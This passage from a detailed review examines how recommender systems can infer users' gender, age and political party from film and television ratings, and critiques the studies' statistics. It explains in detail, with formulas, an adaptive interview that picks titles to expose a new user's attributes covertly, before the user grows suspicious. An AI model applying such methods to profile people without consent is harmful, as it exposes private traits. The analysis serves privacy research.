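The information is spread over much of the catalogue. Strucks tested every film for a difference between the average ratings of men and women, using a strict threshold because he was running thousands of tests. Only 76 films passed. Logistic regression trained on those 76 films had an AUC of 0.80, almost the same as with all 3,706. He then did the opposite and trained it on 3,211 films that had failed the test, and the AUC was 0.79. (The other 419 films had too few ratings from one gender to be tested.)

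The first result is a little less striking than it looks. A gender difference is easier to establish for a film with many ratings, so the 76 films probably include many popular ones and account for far more than 2% of the ratings. Strucks also seems to have selected the films using all users, including those he then tested the classifier on, which would raise the score somewhat. Neither point affects the second result, which matters more for privacy. A user who deleted their ratings of the 76 most clearly gendered films would still be about as easy to classify.

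Lists of "male" and "female" films need careful interpretation. Strucks ranked films by their weights in logistic regression and by their importance in a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. The random forest's top five were *Sense and Sensibility*, *Terminator 2*, *Gone with the Wind*, *Dirty Dancing* and *My Fair Lady*, which most people would probably expect. In logistic regression, the films pointing most strongly to "male" included *Godzilla*, but also *Grand Hotel* and *Simply Irresistible*, a romantic comedy. The two methods' top 100 lists shared only four films.

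A film's weight in logistic regression describes what it adds to the prediction once the classifier has taken all the other films into account, and the weight of a rarely rated film can depend on a handful of people. *Simply Irresistible* may therefore have a large "male" weight even if most of its fans are women. For example, the classifier may already have used their ratings of other romantic comedies to infer that they are probably women. Such weights can help predict gender even if they don't reflect anyone's taste.

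### Genres and content ratings

Genres summarize the pattern more reliably than individual titles do. On MovieLens, men gave a larger share of their ratings than women did to action, adventure, crime, horror, science fiction, thrillers, war films and westerns. Women gave a larger share to children's films, comedies, dramas and musicals. Strucks replaced each user's row with counts of the films the user had rated in each of 18 genres. The AUC was 0.80, only 0.01 lower than with the full list of films. An attacker who knows only these counts can therefore rank users by gender almost as well as one who knows the titles.

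A classifier that ranks users well can still mislabel many of them. In this experiment, the precision was 0.77 and the recall 0.96. If these figures describe men, the classifier also labelled nearly three quarters of the women as men, and its accuracy was about 77%. The attacker would need a different cut-off to find most of the women.

Strucks also counted the films in each genre that a user had *not* rated, and again got an AUC of 0.80. We would expect identical scores whatever people's tastes were, because the two sets of counts contain the same information. If the catalogue has 500 action films, a user who rated 60 of them left 440 unrated. The result therefore doesn't support his interpretation that avoiding a genre is as informative as choosing it.

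When he counted only the genres of films that a user had given one star, the AUC was 0.60. It rose to 0.67 for two stars, 0.73 for three, and 0.78 for both four and five. The films people liked were thus better predictors than the ones they disliked, but part of the difference must come from the amount of data, because low ratings are much rarer than high ones on MovieLens. Shafiloo and colleagues found something similar when they kept only the films that each user had rated at or above that user's average. This removed nearly half of the ratings, but their best accuracy for gender fell only from 80% to 79%.

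Shafiloo and colleagues used information about films' content as well as their genres. For each user, they calculated the shares of rated films in each genre and in each American age rating, from G (suitable for all ages) to NC-17 (adults only). They also averaged the films' Internet Movie Database scores for sex and nudity, violence, profanity, drug use and frightening scenes. Their best model, a small neural network, achieved the 80% accuracy for gender mentioned above. However, their list of inputs also includes the user's age group. If they used it to predict gender, that result depends partly on information the user had disclosed.

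The same summaries predicted age poorly. With seven brackets, accuracy was 41%, only six percentage points better than always guessing the largest bracket, 25 to 34, which contains 35% of MovieLens users. With three groups, accuracy was 65%, about eight points better than always guessing under 35, the group that contains about 57% of users.

By contrast, Bhagat and colleagues achieved an AUC of 0.906 for two age groups by using the individual films. The tasks and measures differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but genres and content ratings may miss much of what distinguishes older from younger users. One thing they miss may be when a film came out. A western from 1953 and one from 1993 can have similar content scores yet appeal to different generations. A classifier with a separate weight for each film can capture that difference without release dates as input.

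### Gender stereotypes as extra evidence

An attacker may also use beliefs about what men and women like. Roy and colleagues tested whether this helps, drawing the beliefs from their own survey. Between November 2023 and March 2024, they asked people, in English and Chinese, how much they liked each of 21 genres. They discarded 47 careless responses and kept 630, from 401 men and 229 women. They then used the answers to predict the respondents' gender.

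People who liked action films very much or extremely had 5.4 times the odds of being men, compared with people who did not like them at all but gave the same answers about other genres. The odds ratio was 4.9 for war films, 3.8 for adventure, 3.7 each for comedy and crime, and 2.0 for horror. The odds ratios for being a woman were 6.7 for family films, 2.8 for animation, and 2.5 each for romance and drama. Roy and colleagues had also expected men to prefer fantasy, but found no clear difference.

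These numbers are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2.1 to 14.2 for action films and 1.3 to 33.4 for family films. Respondents volunteered through social media such as WeChat and Facebook. About 87% were between 21 and 35, and nearly half were students. The result for comedy also conflicts with MovieLens, where comedies made up a larger share of women's ratings than of men's. That could be due to the different populations, the two decades between the datasets, or the survey analysis holding people's answers about other genres constant.

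To use the survey in an attack, Roy and colleagues added two counts to each user's row of ratings: how many times "male" genres appear among the films the user has rated, and how many times "female" genres do. A war film that is also a romance adds one to each count. In ten-fold cross-validation on MovieLens, logistic regression and the support vector machine both had an AUC of 0.87 with the two counts and 0.86 without them. The standard deviation across folds was about 0.015, so this gain is too small to be sure of.

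The improvement was larger on a dataset from Yahoo's film site, with 7,637 users and 207,307 ratings. The AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.83 for logistic regression and from 0.81 to 0.84 for the support vector machine, with a standard deviation of less than 0.01. A larger improvement makes sense here because Yahoo users had rated only about 27 films each, compared with 166 on MovieLens. Anyone who knows the genres can calculate the two counts from the list of rated films, but supplying them saves the classifier from having to learn film by film that, for instance, war films point to men. This helps most when each film has few ratings to learn from.

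Roy and colleagues also report that 74.5% of MovieLens users and 72.5% of Yahoo users fit the stereotypes, meaning that genres associated with the other gender did not outnumber those associated with their own in their history. They describe this as a high degree of alignment that lets an attacker infer gender with high probability. But men make up 71.7% of the MovieLens users and 71.1% of the Yahoo users, so guessing that every user is a man would be right almost as often. The stereotypes are useful as an addition to a trained classifier, but checking which set of genres dominates a person's history is hardly better than guessing.

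## Inferring party affiliation from television ratings

MovieLens does not record its users' politics, so researchers who wanted to infer party affiliation had to collect ratings themselves. In the autumn of 2012, Salamatian, Zhang and colleagues surveyed American television viewers, producing the Politics-and-TV dataset, which they describe in *Managing your Private and Public Data* (2014). Most of the team worked at the media technology company Technicolor, as did most of the people who later used the data to study inference, so the published results do not come from independent groups.

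Market research had already shown that Democrats and Republicans watch different shows. Salamatian and colleagues note, for example, that *The Colbert Report* had a mainly Democratic audience, while Fox News and *Swamp Loggers*, a reality series about a logging crew, appealed mainly to Republicans. The researchers wanted to know whether one person's ratings would reveal that person's party.

### The Politics-and-TV survey

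Respondents first stated their gender, age group, home state and party (Democrat or Republican only). They then saw 50 shows in six panels: sitcoms, reality shows, TV series, talk shows, news and sports. (Salamatian and colleagues also report six to eight shows per panel, which makes 48 at most, so one of these figures must be slightly off.) Respondents were asked to rate only the shows they watched, from one to five stars. Afterwards, they could compare their ratings with each party's averages.

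Asking for party affiliation first may have affected the ratings. Someone who has just ticked "Republican" might rate *The Daily Show* more harshly than they would on an ordinary television site. Salamatian and colleagues do not report reversing the order of the questions.

The researchers recruited people in two phases. In October 2012 they surveyed US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In a first trial, 80% of those who completed the survey were Democrats. The team then ran separate batches for Democrats and Republicans, and ended up with 854 usable surveys, 518 from Democrats and 336 from Republicans. In November, shortly before the presidential election, they put the survey on a public website, PoliticsandMedia.org, and advertised it through Google and the service MyLikes. This added 364 people, 226 Democrats and 138 Republicans. The full dataset has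 1,218 respondents, 744 Democrats and 474 Republicans.

Always guessing "Democrat" is right for 61% of the participants. This figure partly reflects the researchers' decision to recruit by party. In the trial batch, the same guess would have been right 80% of the time. Recruiting by party also gave paid workers a reason to claim whichever affiliation a batch required, and Salamatian and colleagues mention no check for false claims.

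Later papers include fewer of these people. Bhagat and colleagues kept those who had rated at least ten shows, while Ioannidis and colleagues kept only those who had rated more than 40, because they wanted a dataset in which nearly everyone had rated nearly every show. In such a dataset, knowing which shows a person rated reveals almost nothing about their party affiliation, so any information about it must come from the number of stars they gave each show.

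| | Salamatian and colleagues | Bhagat and colleagues | Ioannidis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,218 | 992 | 365 |
| Shows rated, minimum | at least some | 10 | 41 |
| Shows rated, average | not given | 30 | 49 |
| Democrats (base rate) | 61% | about 62% | about 58% |
| Women | not given | about 64% | about 73% |

Among the 992 people, there were 1.6 Democrats for every Republican, but Democrats gave 2.1 times as many ratings. Democrats rated about 33 shows each on average and Republicans about 25, so the number of shows a person rated was itself a clue to their party. Among the 365 people, both ratios were 1.4, so the number of shows rated was no longer a clue.

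Of those 365 people, 280 had rated all 50 shows, which included sitcoms, dramas, talk shows, reality shows, news programmes and sports broadcasts. It is unlikely that so many people had watched them all, and many probably ignored the instruction and rated shows they knew only by reputation. Some may have clicked through the panels to get paid, which would add noise and make party harder to infer. Others may have given one star to a news channel they never watched because they disliked its politics. Such a rating is close to a political statement, and would make party easier to infer from this survey than from a record of what people watched.

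### Predicting party from five shows and from fifty

Salamatian and colleagues found that about a third of the shows correlated strongly with party affiliation. They did not define "strongly", so the count is only a rough guide.

For their simplest attack, they took the five shows that most respondents had watched: *The Daily Show with Jon Stewart*, *The Colbert Report*, NFL football, *The Big Bang Theory* and *Family Guy*. They recorded only whether each person liked each show, which meant rating it four or five stars. A low rating and no rating both counted as "not liked". Five yes-or-no answers can form 2⁵, or 32, patterns. For each pattern, the attacker guesses the party more common among people with that pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 Democrats and 12 Republicans liked the first two shows and none of the others. The attacker would label all 102 as Democrats and be wrong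 about 12 of them.

This method was right for about 865 of the 1,218 respondents (71%), compared with 744 (61%) for the constant guess, so it made about a quarter fewer errors. Salamatian and colleagues also express the leak as 0.191 bits of mutual information. They do not mention testing the rule on people it had not learned from, so 71% may be too high, but the excess should be small because there are an average of 38 respondents for each pattern.

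Later papers misreport this result. Ioannidis and colleagues write that an attacker needs only a user's ratings of "her 5 most-watched TV shows". The five shows were actually the same for everyone, and the attacker also made a guess about people who had watched none of them. The 71% accuracy therefore does not show how well an attack based on each person's own favourites would work. Bhagat and colleagues mention five shows that "immediately reveal" a user's political views, but the method is wrong about 29% of the time. They also credit the finding to an earlier theoretical paper by Calmon and Fawaz, although Salamatian and colleagues say that this paper contained no evaluation.

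Bhagat and colleagues tested four classifiers on everything the 992 respondents had rated. These are the AUCs:

| Classifier | Party | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.778 | 0.756 |
| Naive Bayes, multinomial | 0.758 | 0.753 |
| Matrix factorization with attribute biases | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 0.737 | 0.613 |

Logistic regression did best, as it had on films. With a sample of this size, chance can move such an AUC by about 0.03 in either direction, so the table does not show that party is easier to infer than gender. Both scores are well below those for full MovieLens histories, but the classifier had only about 30 ratings per person. On MovieLens, Strucks's gender classifier did worse than this with 20 ratings per user and needed up to 100 to match it. A rating from this survey therefore seems to help an attacker at least as much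 as a typical film rating. This is plausible because the researchers already knew that some audiences were partisan, and included shows such as Fox News.

The other 45 shows seem to have added little. If the classifier's scores for each party follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.778 corresponds to about 72% accuracy at the best cut-off, barely above the 71% from five shows. The comparison is rough because it depends on that assumption and the two results come from different subsets of respondents. In MovieLens, by contrast, removing the most predictive films made almost no difference.

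Salamatian and colleagues also ran logistic regression on all 1,218 people, with ten-fold cross-validation. It did almost as well with liked-or-not data, in which a show with one to three stars counted the same as an unrated one, as with the full star ratings. An attacker therefore loses little by not knowing whether a show got four stars or five, or whether a person disliked a show or never watched it. Salamatian and colleagues conclude that an attacker can ignore the stars and look only at whether a user rated a show. This goes further than their test, which doesn't show how well the attack would work with only a list of shows watched.

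### Political shows and ordinary entertainment

Several of the shows most indicative of party are about politics. *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report* made fun of politicians, mostly conservative ones, and *The O'Reilly Factor* was a conservative talk show on Fox News. An observer could guess how someone who gives *The O'Reilly Factor* five stars votes without using a classifier. It would be more worrying if ratings of sitcoms and sports also revealed party, but neither Salamatian and colleagues nor Bhagat and colleagues report results with the political shows removed.

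One part of the original analysis suggests that accuracy would fall. Salamatian and colleagues grouped respondents with similar likes into 25 clusters and listed the three most-watched shows for five of them. In the Republican cluster, these were Fox News, NFL football and *The O'Reilly Factor*. *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report* led both Democratic clusters. The other two clusters had about the same mix of parties as the whole sample, and their lists were mostly entertainment: *Family Guy*, NFL football and the crime drama *Dexter* in one, and *Modern Family*, *The Big Bang Theory* and CNN in the other.

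How the survey recruited people may have exaggerated the role of political shows. An advertisement for PoliticsandMedia.org days before a presidential election attracts people who care about politics, who are probably more likely than others to watch political television.

*Coming apart?* (Bertrand and Kamenica, 2020), a much larger study, avoids this problem. It used an annual market research survey of between 15,000 and 22,000 Americans, which asked about hundreds of magazines, television shows and new films. Respondents said only whether they had seen a show, and did not rate it. The two economists measured how far apart groups of Americans are culturally by how often a program could guess a person's group, which is in effect an attribute inference attack.

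The researchers compared people who called themselves liberal with people who called themselves conservative, leaving out those in the middle. They sampled equal numbers of each, 4,864 people a year in total, so the base rate was 50%. They trained the program on 70% of the people and tested it on the other 30%. It combined three methods: a form of regression that penalizes large weights, a decision tree, and a random forest. They repeated the procedure 25 times with new random samples and averaged the results.

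In 2009, the full list of shows a person had watched predicted their ideology correctly 71% of the time. The five shows in Politics-and-TV gave the same accuracy, but the 2009 result is stronger because it is 21 points above the base rate instead of ten, and removes 42% of the errors. Leaving out people in the ideological middle makes the task easier, though, since those who remain are further apart in their views.

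The best single show, *The O'Reilly Factor*, gave only 57%. With equal groups, the accuracy of a single yes-or-no question about a show with a conservative audience is

50% + (share of conservatives who watched − share of liberals who watched) ÷ 2.

An accuracy of 57% therefore means a gap of about 14 percentage points between the two groups. If 15% of conservatives and 1% of liberals had watched the show, for example, about 94% of its viewers would have been conservative. The question would still be of little use overall, because it would barely help classify the large majority who had not watched.

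The most telling shows changed a great deal over the years. These are the top five for two of them, with the accuracy of each show on its own:

| 2001 | 2009 |
|---|---|
| College football (conservative), 53.8% | *The O'Reilly Factor* (conservative), 57.2% |
| Academy Awards (liberal), 53.4% | *Hannity & Colmes* (conservative), 56.4% |
| *Will & Grace* (liberal), 53.3% | *Fox and Friends* (conservative), 55.8% |
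| *Ally McBeal* (liberal), 52.9% | *The Daily Show* (liberal), 55.4% |
| Grammy Awards (liberal), 52.9% | *Fox Report with Shepard Smith* (conservative), 54.8% |

Every show in the 2009 column deals with news or politics, and none in the 2001 column does. Much of this change is due to the survey, which added cable shows in 2009. Bertrand and Kamenica found that the accuracy from all shows together had been mostly stable since the end of the 1990s, so before 2009 the program reached a similar accuracy without the cable news shows that later topped the list. This is the best available evidence that ordinary entertainment and sport carry information about a person's politics. Each show adds only a little, so an attacker needs a long list.

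The two studies therefore differ on whether a few shows are enough. In Politics-and-TV, five shows predicted party affiliation nearly as well as fifty, but in the market research survey, the best single show was a much weaker predictor than the full list. This is probably because political comedy was unusually popular among the people who answered the 2012 Politics-and-TV survey. *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report* were among their five most-watched shows. Most people in the general population watched neither, so an attacker would have to rely on the other shows they watched.

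Films also helped predict ideology, but overall television predicted it better than films or magazines did. In 2009, knowing whether a person had seen *Juno* was enough to guess their ideology correctly 56.2% of the time, almost as often as with *The O'Reilly Factor*. Liberals were more likely to have seen *Juno*. *No Country for Old Men*, whose audience also leaned liberal, came next at 54.2%, while *National Treasure 2*, which conservatives favored, gave 52.3%.

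### People in neither party

In Politics-and-TV, everyone had to choose between two parties, and Bertrand and Kamenica excluded people in the middle, but a real service cannot do either. Advanced Television's *Impact of US political attitudes on TV viewing* (2024) reports a survey by Hub Entertainment Research and the Advertising Research Foundation in which 41% of viewers called themselves moderate, 30% conservative and 29% liberal. Streaming Media's *New Research Uncovers the Impact of Political Attitudes on TV Viewing* gives the sample as 1,600 people aged 16 to 74 who had broadband at home.

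If 41% of a service's users belong to neither party, and a two-party classifier is right about 71% of the others, only 42% of its labels are correct, because it labels everyone. This is only an illustration, since moderates are not the same people as independents, and many independents lean toward one party. The attacker could reduce the errors by keeping only the classifier's most confident predictions, or by training it on three groups. The two-party results do not show how well either approach would work.

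The errors would also affect some groups more than others. In a 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, reported by Newsday, just under half of Democrats had watched clips from late-night talk shows at least once a month over the past year, compared with about a quarter of both Republicans and independents. In a population split equally between Democrats and Republicans, guessing party from this habit alone would be right a little over 60% of the time. But an attacker who relied on it would label most independents as Republicans, because the two groups watch these clips at about the same rate.

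PBS also reports from the poll that about seven in ten adults under 30 had watched such clips in the past year, compared with 56% of those aged 60 or older. A classifier that treats watching clips as a sign that someone is a Democrat will therefore tend to mislabel young Republicans more often than older ones.

Ratings of some shows are of little use for inferring party affiliation. Researchers at USC Annenberg surveyed more than 3,000 people and divided them by political belief into "Blues", "Purples" and "Reds". The groups preferred different entertainment, but certain shows appealed to all three. New America's *In a Deeply Divided Country, Viewers Find Common Ground in Entertainment* (2025) likewise found that a large majority of viewers across the political spectrum said they enjoyed stories about work, family and caregiving. This finding is limited evidence against inference because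 it concerns themes, whereas a classifier uses individual titles. Liberals and conservatives can both enjoy family stories and still choose different ones.

### Measured viewing and recent experiments

All the results so far depend on people's own reports of their viewing and politics, but researchers have also obtained records of both. PsyPost's *Partisan TV consumption more widespread and isolated than previously thought* describes a study that linked viewing data from Nielsen, which installs meters in a panel of American homes, to public voter registration records. The study also used cable-box data collected by the company FourthWall. These sources avoid two weaknesses of Politics-and-TV, whose participants could falsely claim to have watched 50 shows or pick a party to qualify for payment.

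According to PoliSciData's *One in Seven Americans Watch Partisan TV Heavily*, the study examined the size and isolation of partisan audiences by measuring hours per channel, which do not show which sitcoms or dramas a household prefers. The share of heavy viewers still gives a rough idea of how accurately an attacker could infer party from partisan channels alone. If the two parties were equal in size, an attacker who could name the party of every heavy viewer and guessed at random for the other six in seven people would be right 57% of the time. Lighter viewing of these channels would provide some further clues, but an attacker aiming for 70% would probably also need to know what people watch for entertainment.

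One experiment suggests that inference may work better for some groups than for others. According to the University of Illinois' *Professor surveys more than 1,200 participants regarding viewing intentions* (2026), a researcher named Coles recruited equal numbers of Black Democrats, Black Republicans, white Democrats and white Republicans, and showed them four tweets praising a television show that did not exist. Coles varied the names and profile pictures so that the people praising the show did or did not seem to share the participant's party or race. The results suggest that the partisan divide in viewing depends on several group identities at once, and on whether people believe that others like them watch a show and would approve of it.

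A news summary, *White Republicans are the most selective TV viewers* (2026), reports that white partisans account for most of the divide. If real viewing follows the same pattern, a classifier trained on a mixed population would infer party more accurately for white users than for Black users, and its overall accuracy would not show the difference. Politics-and-TV cannot test this because it did not record race. The experiment also differs from an attack on a rating history because it measured whether people intended to watch a fictitious show after seeing an endorsement.

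Surveys and experiments since 2024 show that viewing still differs by party, but they compare groups and do not test a classifier on individuals. The 71% that Bertrand and Kamenica measured on a large sample dates from 2009. Their political comparison ends that year because many more respondents stopped stating their ideology. Audiences have since moved to streaming services with much larger catalogues. Bertrand and Kamenica note that more choice could make viewing histories more revealing if shows cater to one side, or less revealing if people follow tastes unrelated to politics. Over the years they studied, the growing number of shows did not make liberals and conservatives easier to tell apart.

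## Choosing which titles to ask about

A film or television service knows little about a new user, so it may ask them to rate a few titles before it recommends anything. The user cannot see why the service picked those titles. Bhagat and colleagues studied a recommender that picks them to find out the user's gender, age group or party affiliation. It is designed to do this in only a few questions, before the user becomes suspicious. A service has a reason to infer these facts because many people leave them out of their profiles. Studies of Facebook that they cite found that about 20% of users did not disclose their gender, almost 30% their age and more than 95% their political affiliation.

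The attack needs a classifier that works with few ratings and a rule for choosing the next title.

### The factor-based classifier

The classifier uses matrix factorization with an attribute bias, as described earlier. The formula for a rating is

r = m + u · v + x × b + e

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | the stars the user gives the title |
| m | the midpoint between the two groups' average ratings of the title |
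| u | the user's vector |
| v | the title's vector |
| x | the user's group, here +1 for women and −1 for men |
| b | the title's attribute bias |
| e | noise |

The service has learned m, v and b from labelled users. It is trying to find a new user's x, but u is also unknown.

To make the problem solvable, the service assumes that the noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on zero, with variance σ². It also assumes that each number in the user's vector follows a bell curve centred on zero, with variance τ², and does not depend on the user's group. The service starts by treating both groups as equally likely.

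Suppose the user has rated several titles. Let y be the list of those ratings after subtracting each title's midpoint, let b now be the list of the titles' biases, and let V be the table that has the titles' vectors as its rows. If the service knew u, it would expect y to be close to Vu + b for a woman and Vu − b for a man. Since it does not, it averages over every possible u, giving more weight to the more probable ones. With bell curves, the average has an exact formula. The probability of the ratings y for a user in group x is proportional to

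exp(−(y − xb)ᵀ M (y − xb) ÷ 2σ²), where M = I − V(VᵀV + λI)⁻¹Vᵀ and λ = σ² ÷ τ².

Here exp means "e to the power of", ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. M reduces the weight of any pattern in the ratings that the user's personal taste could explain. For example, if someone rates five costume dramas highly, those ratings count partly as one fact about that person's taste instead of five separate clues.

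Bayes' rule now gives the odds that the user is a woman: the probability of the ratings for x = +1 divided by their probability for x = −1. The terms that contain only y or only b are the same for both groups and cancel, which leaves

log odds = 2 bᵀMy ÷ σ².

The classifier predicts "woman" if this number is positive and "man" if it is negative. The log odds convert to a probability in the same way as the total in logistic regression. If the groups differ in size, the service can add the logarithm of the ratio of women to men, which is about −0.93 for MovieLens.

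The score bᵀMy is a weighted sum of the ratings, so the rule is linear, like logistic regression, but each title's weight depends on which other titles the user has rated. A single factorization supplies the weights for every possible set of titles, so the service can recalculate them after each answer without retraining.

### An example with two films

In the earlier example, *The Color Purple* has a midpoint of 3.8 stars and a bias of 0.3. Both groups give *The Shawshank Redemption* 4.0 stars, so its bias is zero. For simplicity, each vector here is a single number that stands for serious drama. It is 1 for both films, and σ² and τ² are also 1. All these numbers are invented.

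Then VᵀV is 1 + 1 = 2 and λ is 1, so every cell of V(VᵀV + λI)⁻¹Vᵀ is 1/3. M therefore has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere. Multiplying M by the biases gives a weight of 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 for *The Color Purple* and 0.3 × (−1/3) = −0.1 for *The Shawshank Redemption*. If the user has rated only *The Color Purple*, its weight is 0.15. The table shows the result for a user who gives *The Color Purple* five stars, 1.2 above its midpoint.

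| Stars for *The Shawshank Redemption* | Score | Log odds | Probability of "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not asked | 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18 | 0.36 | 59% |
| 5 | 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.14 | 0.28 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.34 | 0.68 | 66% |

*The Shawshank Redemption* helps to infer gender when combined with a rating for *The Color Purple*, even though men and women like *The Shawshank Redemption* equally. A user who gives both films five stars probably loves serious drama, so the high rating for *The Color Purple* is less informative about gender. A user who gives *The Color Purple* five stars but is lukewarm about *The Shawshank Redemption* probably doesn't have that general taste, so being a woman better explains the high rating.

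### A fixed order and an adaptive order

The simpler way to choose questions is to sort the titles by the absolute value of their attribute bias and ask everyone about them in that order, starting with the largest. Bhagat and colleagues call this MaxGap.

The adaptive method chooses the title that would leave the smallest expected error. For each title the user has not yet rated, the service considers every rating the user might give, calculates how likely it would then be to guess the wrong group, and averages these chances, weighted by the probability of each rating. It asks about the title with the lowest average, records the answer, and repeats the calculation until the probability of one group is high enough.

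MaxGap and the adaptive method can disagree on the first question. In the example above, asking only about *The Color Purple* would let the service guess correctly 58.4% of the time. Asking only about a film with a smaller bias of 0.25 and a vector of zero, so that personal taste does not affect its ratings, would raise that to 59.9%, because the ratings within each group vary less. MaxGap would start with *The Color Purple*, and the adaptive method would start with the other film. After *The Color Purple*, a question about *The Shawshank Redemption* would raise the expected accuracy from 58.4% to 59.7%, but MaxGap would leave *The Shawshank Redemption* until last because its bias is zero.

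Under the Gaussian assumptions of Bhagat and colleagues, the adaptive choice of the next title depends only on which titles the user has rated, not on how many stars they gave, although the paper describes it as depending on the user's previous ratings. The stars given to earlier titles shift the predicted rating for the next title by the same amount whether the user is a man or a woman. They change neither the gap between the two predictions nor the spread around them, so the ranking of the remaining titles stays the same. The stars affect only the current guess about the user's gender and when to stop asking. If every user could rate every title, the service could work out the whole order in advance. The adaptive method is therefore closer to MaxGap than its name suggests. Its advantage comes from allowing for differences in personal taste and for overlap between titles.

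The service must compare thousands of titles between one question and the next, so speed matters. The expected error has an exact formula, which avoids averaging over possible ratings numerically. The slow part is inverting the matrix VᵀV + λI for every candidate title. However, adding a title changes that matrix only by vvᵀ, the title's vector multiplied by itself. If S is the old matrix, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse directly:

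S⁻¹ − S⁻¹vvᵀS⁻¹ ÷ (1 + vᵀS⁻¹v).

With vectors of length d, this takes on the order of d² multiplications, while a new inversion takes about d³. For the 20-number vectors that Bhagat and colleagues used, that is roughly 400 instead of 8,000. Computing the expected error also requires the determinant of the matrix, which the service can update by multiplying it by 1 + vᵀS⁻¹v. (The published formula has S instead of S⁻¹.) In their timings, the version without updates was slightly faster for the first few questions, but the updates sped up longer interviews by up to 30%.

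### Accuracy after ten and twenty questions

Bhagat and colleagues tested the attack on gender and age in MovieLens, gender in the Flixster sample, and gender and party in the television survey. They learned the title vectors and biases from one set of users and simulated the interview with the others, answering each question with the rating the user had actually given. Each interview had up to 100 questions about films or 50 about television shows.

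Bhagat and colleagues compared MaxGap with two other fixed orders: a random one, and one that begins with the titles whose ratings vary most. MaxGap had the highest AUC of the three over the first ten questions in all five cases. After ten questions, the adaptive method's accuracy was 3% to 20% higher than that of simpler ways of choosing titles, including random order. The paper does not specify whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. The researchers describe the adaptive method's accuracy after 20 films as "reasonably close" to that of standard classifiers with full histories.

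The adaptive method also beat logistic regression and multinomial naive Bayes when all three could select their own questions, with an AUC 10% to 30% higher on the film data. But the comparison favoured the factor-based classifier in two ways. First, the other two were trained on full histories, with a zero for every unrated film, so after a user had answered ten questions, they treated every film not yet asked about as unrated. Versions trained on short histories might have done better. Second, they selected questions by a cruder method, which predicts one rating for each title and calculates how confident the classifier would be if the user gave that rating. This overlooks titles for which a surprising answer would be informative.

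The cruder method also hurt the factor-based classifier in Bhagat and colleagues' tests. With it, the classifier did nearly as well as with the exact calculation on the television data, but much worse on the film data. They traced the problem to noise in the ratings, because the method worked well when they set the classifier's noise level low and failed at the higher level that suited the data. The results therefore support using the exact calculation more clearly than they support choosing the factor-based classifier over logistic regression.

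Logistic regression and naive Bayes also often assigned very high confidence to their misclassifications. A service that stopped asking about titles as soon as its classifier reached high confidence would therefore end many interviews too early.

### Why the fixed order does nearly as well

MaxGap did about as well as the adaptive method for gender on MovieLens and party in the television survey. MovieLens films had the largest gender biases of the five cases, so the top of the list contained many informative questions. When a few titles are very informative, both methods select them early, and a better order adds little. Gender biases were smallest in the television survey, where MaxGap did worst.

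The biases for party were not especially large. Bhagat and colleagues attribute MaxGap's success to most respondents having rated every show, which meant the program could nearly always ask about the few most partisan ones. This is an exaggeration, since the average respondent had rated 30 of the 50 shows. Still, the program could ask about a given show far more often than about a given film on MovieLens, where users had rated about one film in twenty.

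The noise setting, λ, probably helped as well. Bhagat and colleagues chose it by cross-validation, which gave 100 for gender and 200 for age on MovieLens, 200 on Flixster and 10 in the television survey. A larger λ makes the classifier correct less for personal taste and brings the adaptive order closer to a simple ranking by bias. If correcting for taste had been very valuable, cross-validation should have produced smaller values.

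### Whether users would notice

A user who answered the questions and then received poor recommendations might become suspicious. To check how well the answers predicted a user's tastes, Bhagat and colleagues set aside ten ratings from each user and predicted them from the answers. They measured the typical size of the mistakes by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared mistake. The adaptive order's RMSE was close to that of a random order in all five cases. It was also similar to the RMSE from asking first about the titles whose ratings vary most, which earlier researchers had found efficient for learning a new user's tastes. MaxGap was visibly worse only for gender in the television survey.

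The service can therefore use the same answers to classify users and to recommend titles. This makes sense because the answers are genuine ratings, and how someone rates a film that divides men from women usually reveals something about their taste as well. Because the users were simulated, the test does not show whether people would notice anything odd about the questions. A list that goes from *Dirty Dancing* to *Terminator 2* might look strange, or it might look like an ordinary mix of popular films.

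### Questions that users cannot answer

The simulation could ask only about titles that a user had already rated. A real newcomer has not seen most of the catalogue, so the service might have to show many titles to get ten ratings. But the simulated attacker also could not ask about revealing films that a person had seen but never rated. These limits bias the results in opposite directions, and the experiments do not show which has the larger effect.

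The average score after a given number of questions covers only the users who had rated enough titles, so the score after 100 questions comes from the more active half of MovieLens users. An increase between 20 and 100 questions could partly reflect this difference in users.

Because the factor-based classifier doesn't account for which titles a person chose to rate, it performs worse than logistic regression on full histories, most clearly on Flixster (an AUC of 0.650 against 0.861). A sensible attacker might use the factor-based classifier for the first few questions and switch to logistic regression as the history grows.

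Sun, Li and Zha (2017), in *Inferring Private Demographics of New Users in Recommender Systems*, designed an interview that allows for titles the user does not know. The service asks questions such as "Do you like *Sense and Sensibility*?" and the user answers "like", "dislike" or "unknown". Unlike in the Gaussian method, the next question depends on the user's answer, so the interview forms a tree with three branches at every step. For each question, a program picks the title that best reduces a combination of the errors in predicting ratings and predicting the attribute.

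In one MovieLens example, the simulated user answered "unknown" for *Terminator 2* but liked *Sense and Sensibility* and *Groundhog Day*. The program predicted that the user was female and recommended *Casablanca* first. Another user liked *Terminator 2* and *Independence Day*, answered "unknown" for *Dangerous Liaisons* and disliked *Peter Pan*. The program predicted that this user was male and recommended *The Matrix*. "Unknown" meant that the rating was missing from the data available to the program, so the person may have watched the film without rating it.

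Sun and colleagues report 69% accuracy for gender after ten questions and call this promising because earlier researchers had reached 80% with full rating histories. But guessing "male" for every MovieLens user would be right 71.7% of the time, so if the 69% is ordinary accuracy, the attack did worse than that guess. The 69% may instead be an F-score, a combination of precision and recall that they plot for the same experiment. If they averaged the F-scores for men and women, weighted by group size, guessing "male" every time would score about 60%, and the questions would have helped.

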